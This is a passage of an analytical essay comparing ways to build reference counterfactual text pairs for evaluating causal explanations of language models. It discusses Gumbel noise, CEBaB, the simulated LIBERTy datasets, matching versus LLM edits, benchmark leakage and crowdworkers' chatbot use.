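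If nobody stored the noise used to generate a text, it has to be inferred. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) drew noise values at random from those that would have produced the observed text. They used this method to study changes to a model, such as editing a fact it has learned, and found that even narrow changes had side effects. For example, a change aimed at gender also altered unrelated sentences. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) works with student writing and uses the recovered noise to control how closely a new version resembles the original.

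These methods depend on an assumption that no amount of data can check. Suppose the next word can be "busy", "hard" or "rewarding", with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the model picks "busy". After a change to the prompt, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. One sampler uses Gumbel noise. The other lists the words in that order and draws a single number between 0 and 1, choosing "busy" below 0.4, "hard" between 0.4 and 0.7, and "rewarding" above that. With the new probabilities, its boundaries move to 0.1 and 0.4. The two samplers produce the same words equally often in ordinary use, but they disagree about what would have replaced "busy":

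| Word after the change | Gumbel noise | One number, ordered list |
|---|---|---|
| busy | 25% | 25% |
| hard | 17% | 75% |
| rewarding | 58% | 0% |

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, counterfactuals are not unique. They defend the Gumbel version on the grounds that it is simple and has long been used in research on how people choose.

Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, questions whether stored noise is needed. If a language model is truly random, running it on another prompt gives what it would have written for that prompt. Reusing noise adds a preference for outputs close to the original. Beckers considers this useful for some purposes but harmful when searching for a small change to a prompt that leads to a very different answer. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the method always raises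 the probability of the word originally chosen.

This preference would probably help in writing test pairs, where the aim is to keep incidental wording the same. On Beckers's view, a random rewrite is also a legitimate counterfactual, but researchers would have to average over many. Toker and colleagues list both averaging and stored noise as alternatives to temperature zero. Stored noise would have required a different generator, because it needs access to the sampler, which the most popular commercial models do not provide. The dispute disappears at temperature zero, since the model is then, at least approximately, a fixed function from prompt to text.

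### Three datasets and what readers found in them

The causal graph for the nurses comes from a study of violence against nurses in Minnesota, with some simplifications. In the second dataset, patients describe their symptoms on a medical forum, and the explained model predicts the disease. The causal order is reversed here, with the disease causing the symptoms, so making a headache milder does not change the disease. Light sensitivity and nasal congestion also worsen headaches. The third dataset contains personal statements by job applicants. Gender, race and age affect education, which affects most of the other qualifications, and these determine the applicant's quality.

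| | Workplace violence | Disease detection | CV screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes to predict | None, verbal, physical | Migraine, sinusitis, influenza | Not recommended, potential hire, recommended |
| Concepts that can change | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Average words per text | 351 | 311 | 313 |
| Pairs for testing | 1,317 | 932 | 998 |
| Concept values readers found | 97.9% | 100% | 84.7% |
| Plausibility of the counterfactual (1 to 5) | 4.63 | 4.62 | 4.07 |

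Each dataset also has 1,500 texts for training and testing the explained models and 500 for training explanation methods. None of these texts has a counterfactual.

The texts are far longer than CEBaB's reviews, but there are fewer pairs, and they cover more kinds of change. The job applications allow 48 changes, such as from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate, if each direction is counted separately, so each change has about 21 pairs on average. That is enough to compare methods overall but not to measure a method's accuracy on a particular change.

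Toker and colleagues had 13 graduates judge 349 single texts and 312 pairs. On average, the readers found 94.2% of the concept values stated or implied in the texts, and rated the texts 4.85 out of 5 for fluency and 4.79 for coherence. For each pair, they rated how likely it was that the same person had written the second text in a parallel world where the concept was different, giving an average of 4.44 out of 5.

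The plausibility rating cannot confirm that a counterfactual is correct, because the equations determine that James would have worked in intensive care, and readers cannot know this. The search for concept values is the more important check, because if a text never mentions the applicant's race, changing race in the equations may not change anything in the text that the explained model could respond to.

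About 15% of the values were missing from the job applications. Toker and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive concepts more heavily in the applications than in the interviews. But the nurse interviews also contain race, gender and age, and readers found nearly all of them. A simpler explanation is that the interviewer asks the nurse about each concept, while an applicant has to work it into a personal statement. One simulated applicant writes about "My medium socioeconomic background", a phrase few people would use.

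### How the explanation methods scored

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained three of them on the simulated data (DeBERTa, T5 and the small language model Qwen 2.5), and gave the other two, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, only instructions. The explanation methods included five kinds of matching, each averaging over three matched texts:

- **Fine-tuned matching** compares texts using a DeBERTa encoder that has learned to predict the outcome, such as the disease.
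- **ConVecs** compares the probabilities that a classifier gives for every concept value.
- **Approx** works as on CEBaB, but allows one mismatch if necessary.
- The last two use ordinary encoders, one trained for sentence similarity and one with only general pretraining.

Gemini 1.5 Pro produced the language-model edits by rewriting each text. The researchers used LEACE, a newer relative of INLP, only for the diseases, where a symptom can be absent.

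| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness | Error on DeBERTa | Error on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| ConVecs | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| General pretraining | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Language-model edits | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| LEACE (diseases only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 | Not tested |

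Edits by language models clearly outperformed matching on CEBaB, but here they did worse on average than every matching method. Toker and colleagues attribute this to the difference between imitating human editors and reproducing a causal process.

How well fine-tuned matching works depends heavily on which model it explains. It did best on a DeBERTa model trained to predict the outcome. Its encoder is also a DeBERTa model trained that way, so the two probably respond to the same features of a text. For Llama 3.1, fine-tuned matching had an average error of 0.41, compared with 0.42 for both ordinary encoders. For GPT-4o's judgements of job applications, language-model edits had the lowest error (0.43, against 0.50 for fine-tuned matching). The 0.34 in the table is therefore not a good guide to how well fine-tuned matching would explain a large commercial model.

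This encoder may also bias the estimates toward zero. Because it has learned to predict the outcome, it may select matches with the same outcome as the original text, and the estimated effect is near zero when the explained model's predictions for the two texts are similar. Gat and colleagues left the star rating out of their matching for a related reason. But this bias cannot explain the results on DeBERTa. In the nurse interviews, a typical concept change moved DeBERTa's probabilities by an L2 distance of at least 0.42, which is the error that an estimate of zero would have. Fine-tuned matching had a mean error of 0.11 there.

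Another puzzling result is that the language-model edits had an order-faithfulness of only 0.10 for Llama 3.1 on the diseases, when guessing the signs at random would give about 0.5. Ties may explain the low score. If two edits both leave the model's output unchanged, their difference is zero, which has no sign and so presumably counts as wrong. If this happened often, the score reflects edits that had no effect more than edits that got the order backwards.

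Toker and colleagues also used the methods to rank the concepts by overall importance for each model. Averaged over the three datasets, fine-tuned matching ordered 84% of concept pairs correctly, ConVecs 82%, Approx 77% and language-model edits 62%. ConceptSHAP ordered only 41% correctly, which is worse than a random ranking.

### Four ways to ask for an edit

Before the main comparison, the researchers tried four prompts for Gemini's edits, using the job applications and the three trained models.

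| Prompt | What it tells Gemini | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Change | Change the concept | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fix All | Described as keeping all other concepts fixed | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Fix Confounders | Keep the confounders fixed | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mediators and Confounders | Keep the confounders fixed; the mediators may change | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Toker and colleagues call the last prompt the best and used it in the main comparison, although Fix All had better figures. The choice did not determine the overall ranking, because the difference of 0.03 is much smaller than the gap between the edits and most matching methods.

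It is also unclear whether Fix All targeted the direct effect, as its description suggests. The printed prompt lists all the concepts, with a note that some are causally linked to the target and "may require adjustments to maintain logical consistency". If Gemini received this version, the better score would suggest only that Gemini did at least as well when it had to infer which concepts depend on which, and would not be evidence for holding mediators fixed. All three prompts that mentioned other concepts scored better than the one that did not.

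### How strongly models react to race, gender and age

The pairs can also show how much a model responds to each concept, without any explanation method. For each pair, Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, then average these sums over the pairs. The last column below gives the corresponding effect on the simulated outcome.

| Concept changed | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Simulated outcome |
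|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses: race | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Nurses: gender | 0.59 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Nurses: age | 0.30 | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Nurses: department | 1.20 | 0.23 | 1.23 |
| Nurses: licence | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Applicants: race | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Applicants: gender | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Applicants: age | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Applicants: experience | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Applicants: certificates | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

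In the summary of the version they published in July 2026, Toker and colleagues report "markedly reduced sensitivity to demographic concepts" in proprietary models and give training against bias as the likely cause. GPT-4o reacted less to gender and age than the simulated outcome did. But in the nurse interviews, it reacted more strongly to race than the simulated outcome or any other model tested.

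GPT-4o also responded weakly to nursing licences and professional certificates, so its low figures are not confined to demographic concepts. It had never seen the simulated data, so it could not have learned how much a certificate counts in these equations. Llama's figures for the nurses are nearly the same whichever concept was changed, which looks more like a reaction to any rewording than to the concepts. Bias training may well have played a part, but these comparisons cannot separate its effect from that of unfamiliarity with the simulation.

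Among the trained models, Qwen came closest to the equations on the nurse data, with 1.31 for both gender and department, and Toker and colleagues call it the most accurate of the three. On the job applications, however, DeBERTa was somewhat closer on average, and Qwen predicted the applicant's quality correctly only 49% of the time.

### Why the equations need not be true

These equations do not describe real nurses. The numbers for race run from 0 for African American to 3 for Asian, so changing an African American nurse to Asian shifts the department score three times as much as changing the nurse to Hispanic, a difference with no basis in how hospitals work.

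Toker and colleagues reply that the test concerns the explained model, not the world, so it doesn't matter whether that model has learned a real cause, an invented one or a meaningless correlation. The equations only have to supply texts in which a concept has changed in a known way. They add that language models already write a growing share of the texts that other models read, so artificial texts are less unusual than they sound. They still call their references "silver" rather than "gold" because both the causal process and the texts are synthetic.

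The reply answers the complaint that the equations misdescribe nursing, but the equations still affect what the test measures. If they had no link between gender and department, the female version of James would have stayed in psychiatry. GPT-4o would have written a different interview, and the model being explained would probably have shown a different effect of gender. A method that correctly predicts the model's response to gender alone would score well under one set of equations and badly under the other. The references therefore describe the model's behaviour when concepts change together as the equations specify. A different method may work best for a user whose applicants or patients follow other patterns.

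## Why the references disagree and what each costs

Edits by language models predicted effects far better than matching did on CEBaB, but worse on average than every matching method on LIBERTy. The errors are not strictly comparable because the tasks and explained models differ, but the main change was in the error of the edits. For edits written without examples, it rose from 0.32 on CEBaB to 0.55 on LIBERTy. Matching by sentence similarity had an average error of 0.51 on CEBaB (with ten matches) and 0.49 on LIBERTy (with three), and the error of Approx fell from 0.49 to 0.45.

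The results for one matching method also reversed between CEBaB and LIBERTy. Gat and colleagues matched texts using an encoder trained to predict the star rating, and on CEBaB its single best match was no better than a random one (both had an error of 0.66). On LIBERTy, the equivalent method, fine-tuned matching, was the best of all. An explanation of why edits got worse does not account for this second reversal.

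### The case that CEBaB rewards imitation

Toker and colleagues argue that CEBaB's crowdworkers and a language model both edit a finished review, changing as little as they can to meet the goal. Their edits therefore resemble each other, and the explained model responds to them similarly. The language model gets a low error even if a diner who had eaten worse food would have written a completely different review. LIBERTy's reference texts do not come from editing, so the language model no longer benefits from editing as a crowdworker would.

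Nitay Calderon and Roi Reichart, two of the four researchers who make this criticism in LIBERTy, also worked on the earlier study that found edits superior on CEBaB, and Reichart helped create CEBaB.

The tweet dataset supports their case. GPT-4 made its references by editing, and ChatGPT's edits again beat matching. Edits therefore beat matching on both datasets where the references were edits, and did worse on the one where a model wrote each reference text from scratch.

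Toker and colleagues also say that the edits go wrong by following the editor's assumptions instead of the real causal mechanism. This error could not show up on CEBaB, because its graph has no arrows between concepts. In LIBERTy, changing a nurse's gender to female can also change her department, according to equations that were not given to Gemini, the editing model. In 2023, Gat and colleagues warned that language models might misjudge such knock-on changes and called for harder tests to find out.

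### The edits failed where little could spread

If the unseen equations were the main problem, edits should do worst where a change is most likely to affect other concepts. Changes are least likely to do so in the disease dataset. Light sensitivity and nasal congestion can worsen a headache, but the other five symptoms affect nothing else in the text. Someone who removes a fever from a patient's post and leaves the rest alone has made the right change.

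The table compares the three datasets. The second column counts the possible concept changes that cannot affect any other concept in the text. The fourth gives the approximate error of a method that always estimates zero, calculated from the average size of the models' responses. (It counts the undefined cosine distance as 1, and the true figure may be slightly lower.)

| Dataset | Changes that cannot spread | Error of edits | Error of always estimating zero | Sentence similarity | Approx |
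|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | 43% | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Disease detection | 71% | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Job applications | 8% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The edits did worst on the dataset where mediators matter least. On the nurse interviews, they beat both ordinary encoders. Without the disease data, the average error would be about 0.50 for edits and 0.51 for sentence similarity, so the claim that edits lose to every matching method depends on that dataset.

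The rankings of concepts by overall importance show the same pattern. Edits ordered 77% of concept pairs correctly for the nurses, slightly more than the ordinary encoders did, but only 48% for the diseases, about the same as guessing.

Removing a named symptom is one of the simplest edits, so it is suspicious that these edits did worse than no explanation at all. For Llama 3.1, edits with no effect would have given an error of about 0.55, but the actual error was 0.78. There may have been a fault in the prompt, the edits or the scoring. For example, the prompt told Gemini to keep the confounders fixed, and the confounder in this graph is the disease. If that meant removing the light sensitivity while preserving a migraine, Gemini may have kept the post sounding like a migraine. This is a guess, because Toker and colleagues print only the prompts for job applications, but reading a few dozen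 of the disease edits would probably settle it.

Approx's performance is another reason to doubt that mediators explain the result. Approx matches on every other concept, so to estimate the effect of making James female, it looks for a woman who works in psychiatry, although the reference has her in intensive care. This is the same mistake about mediators that an editor makes by leaving the department unchanged, yet Approx still beat the edits by 0.10 on average.

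### What the matching methods had that Gemini lacked

The matching methods could use 500 texts from the simulation, with labels for training the concept classifiers. A method could learn from this data which departments women tend to work in. Gemini had only the text it was editing, a list of concepts and its existing assumptions about nurses. Toker and colleagues acknowledge this difference and conclude that small methods based on causal theory are more promising than large language models. But the comparison does not show how well a language model would do with the same 500 texts. On CEBaB, three example edits in the prompt reduced ChatGPT's error from 0.32 to 0.30. Examples might help more on LIBERTy, where there is more to learn.

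The matching methods also averaged over three texts, whereas the edits apparently used one. On CEBaB, using ten texts instead of one improved sentence-similarity matching by 0.08 and ChatGPT's edits by 0.03. Averaging could explain much of the small gap between the edits and the two ordinary encoders, but not fine-tuned matching's lead of 0.21.

GPT-4o wrote both the matching candidates and the reference texts from the same templates and personas. This probably helps matching, since a match is likely to describe a strong headache in the same phrases as the reference. But sharing a writer with the references isn't enough to make matching better than edits. Matching had a similar advantage on the tweets, where GPT-4 rewrote most of the candidates and made all the references, and it still did worse than edits.

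Having different models write the edits and the references is also not enough to make the edits do badly, since ChatGPT's edits did well on CEBaB, where people wrote the references. The effect of length is harder to judge. LIBERTy's texts average more than 300 words, and a longer text gives an editor more places to miss a mention or change something by accident. But the disease posts, where the edits did worst, are slightly shorter than the texts in the other two datasets.

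### Editing a text or writing it again

Another possible explanation involves no causal mistake by the editor. An edit keeps small details of the original, such as its jokes, complaints and order of points. Keeping them helps only if the reference text does too.

Suppose that an explained model's outputs vary with variance σ² among texts with the same concept values, because the texts differ in such details. Let ρ be the correlation between its output on the edited text and its output on the reference text. Assume that editing and matching both get every concept value right, and that the matches are otherwise unrelated to the reference. The original's output cancels out of the error, which leaves:

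- **One edit:** the expected squared error is 2σ²(1 − ρ).
- **The average of k matches:** the expected squared error is σ²(1 + 1/k).

The edit has a lower error than matching with three matches only if ρ is above 1/3. On CEBaB, the reference edit keeps much of the original's wording. If ρ is 0.8 there, the edit's error is 0.4σ², compared with 1.33σ² for matching. If GPT-4o changes so many details when it rewrites the text that ρ falls to 0.2, the edit's error is 1.6σ² and matching is better.

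GPT-4o does change such details. Toker and colleagues show a pair of medical posts in which the only intended change was to remove a slight general weakness. The second post correctly leaves out the remark about being tired, but it adds that the patient struggles to keep up with the "youthful energy" of a niece and nephew, which hints at the symptom the edit was meant to remove. Simply deleting the remark about tiredness would have matched the instruction better than the reference does.

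The templates and personas keep part of each text the same, so ρ may well be above 1/3, but nobody has published a measurement of it. Still, this explanation fits all three datasets. It is close to the imitation argument, except that the edits would have lost because the references contain incidental changes that no method could predict. The loss would then be weak evidence about whether the edits capture causal effects.

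### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The published results count against mediators as the main cause, and they show that averaging alone is too small an effect. They cannot separate the remaining explanations, because LIBERTy differs from CEBaB in several ways at once. The simulation makes it fairly easy to change one at a time:

- **Report the errors by concept.** A nurse's department and seniority affect no other concept in the interview, while gender and race do. If mediators are the problem, edits should do well on the first two and badly on the others. This needs no new texts.
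- **Tell the editor what else changes.** Gemini could receive all the new concept values, including the move to intensive care. Any remaining error would come from the writing, not from wrong guesses about causes.
- **Make the references by editing.** GPT-4o could edit the original interview to fit the new values instead of writing another one. If Gemini's edits then beat matching, the reversal came largely from rewriting.
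- **Exchange the writers.** GPT-4o could write the edits, and Gemini could write a second set of references. This would show how much a shared writing style is worth.
- **Shorten the texts.** The same simulated nurses could give interviews of 50 words.

The second and third experiments are most informative together. If telling the editor the new values closes the gap, Toker and colleagues are right to blame editors' causal assumptions. If editing the references closes it, how the reference texts were written matters more.

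Another set of references could measure direct effects by changing James's gender in the equations while keeping his department the same. These references would be a fairer test of edits that hold everything else fixed, because such edits are meant to capture the direct effect.

### When an edit is the right question

Defenders of human edits can reply that many users want to know how a model responds to an edited text, not to the text that would exist in another possible world. Suppose a job applicant wonders whether deleting only the mention of her age from her personal statement would change a screening model's verdict. The model's output on the shortened statement answers her question exactly, so there is no unobserved text to approximate. Rerunning a simulation in which she is ten years younger would also change her education and work experience, which is not what she asked about.

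Abraham and colleagues' focus on actual inputs gives this reply some support. CEBaB starts from reviews by real diners, while every person in LIBERTy is invented. A method that imitates editors well is good enough for someone who wants to predict how a model will respond to deliberate edits.

Abraham and colleagues, however, describe their edits as the reviews people would have written after a different meal. A defender who gives this reply would have to drop that description and say instead that CEBaB measures how models respond when crowdworkers rewrite reviews. Applicants editing their own statements may make quite different changes from crowdworkers paid by the edit.

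A regulator may want to know how much worse a hiring model treats women overall, including any disadvantage that reaches them through education or experience. Edits that hold education and experience fixed would miss that indirect disadvantage. A reference built on equations, like Toker and colleagues', suits this question better, provided that the equations resemble the real labour market. They say that the equations don't have to be realistic for comparing explanation methods, but the regulator could not treat effects from unrealistic equations as facts about real applicants.

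Anyone who already has an edited text can run the model on it and does not need an explanation method. Explanation methods are useful when there are too many texts to edit, or when an edit would take too long. They then have to predict how the model would respond to an edit that nobody has made, and CEBaB directly tests how well they do this for short reviews.

### What each kind of pair costs

Gat and colleagues describe manual editing as accurate but expensive. They say keyword replacement has limited coverage and is hard to transfer to other languages, and they see generated text as a compromise. Simulation is a fourth option with different weaknesses.

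| | Word swaps | Crowd edits | Machine edits | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over other concepts | Nearly complete in templates | Depends on the editor; labels catch some mistakes | Depends on the model; classifiers catch some mistakes | Complete for the concept values, weaker for the text |
| Realism | Low in templates, higher in real texts | Real originals with human changes | Real originals with machine changes | Invented people and machine-written texts |
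| Main source of noise | Other associations of a name or word | Differences between editors | The model's habits, such as correcting typos | Incidental changes when the model writes the text again |
| Cost | Almost nothing per pair | About $1.40 per pair for CEBaB | A few seconds of computing per edit | Expert work on the equations, then one model call per text |
| Range of domains | Concepts that a few words express | Texts that workers can understand and edit quickly | Most texts that a model can read | Domains where someone can write plausible equations |
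| Effect measured | Direct | Direct, which equals total if concepts do not affect each other | Direct or total, as the prompt requests, without a guarantee | Total, or direct if the designer holds mediators fixed |

Simulation takes more work than its low cost per text suggests. Toker and colleagues took one causal graph from a published study of nurses and based the other two on statistics and medical knowledge. They also had Gemini derive templates from 1,310 posts on a medical forum and 342 personal statements. A team simulating restaurant reviews would first have to decide how strongly bad food affects waiters. Once the equations exist, though, more pairs cost very little, so a simulation can supply hundreds of examples of a rare change, whereas CEBaB has only 208 pairs in which a negative remark about noise appears or disappears.

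Gat and colleagues found that machine edits are cheap but slow compared with matching. Errors in machine edits are also harder to notice than errors in word swaps. Word swaps remain the best choice for names and pronouns, where a short list covers nearly every case.

### Public test pairs and models that have seen them

Abraham and colleagues put CEBaB, including its test set, online in 2022. A language model later trained on that data could memorize a crowdworker's edit and reproduce it when asked to edit the same review. Its error would then be very low, regardless of how well it modeled concepts such as food or service.

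Leakage is a poor explanation for why edits did better on CEBaB than on LIBERTy. According to OpenAI, the training data for the version of ChatGPT used in the 2023 results ended in September 2021, and the crowdworkers wrote the CEBaB edits in January and February 2022. ChatGPT may have seen some of the original OpenTable reviews, which were already old, but probably not the edits.

There is a real risk that current models have already seen this data. One check is to give a model the original review and the first half of a crowdworker's edit, and ask it to continue. If it often reproduced the worker's invented details or misspellings word for word, it would almost certainly have seen the data. A model that didn't reproduce them could still have learned something from the pairs, so new test data would be safer.

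Leakage does less harm when the explained model is the one that has seen the pairs. A reference effect describes how that model responds to two texts, so it remains correct even if the model remembers them. But the model may behave differently on reviews it hasn't seen.

Simulated data is easier to replace. Toker and colleagues could draw new random numbers to produce pairs that no model has seen, whereas CEBaB would need new crowdworkers. But the simulation's equations are public. A future model trained on them could learn that, in this simulation, men are more likely than women to work in psychiatry or emergency care. Its edits would then score better on LIBERTy without being any better for real nurses, so a new version should change the equations as well as the random numbers.

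### Crowdworkers who use language models

Another problem with repeating CEBaB today is that people paid to write text may have a language model write it. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts and estimated, from keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text, that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated about 30% on a similar task. Asking workers not to use language models and making it harder to do so, such as by disabling copy and paste, cut usage by about half.

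CEBaB itself is probably almost free of this problem. Its workers finished nine months before ChatGPT came out, and their edits contain many human slips, such as "quite" for "quiet". The workers also came from a pool whose earlier work the researchers knew.

Summarizing an abstract takes much longer than changing a sentence in a short review, so workers may be less tempted to use a chatbot for edits like CEBaB's. The temptation would grow with longer texts, which a successor to CEBaB would need. If a third of the workers passed their reviews to a chatbot, the researchers would be paying human prices for machine edits. They might also conclude that language models edit just like people, because some of the supposedly human edits in the comparison came from language models.
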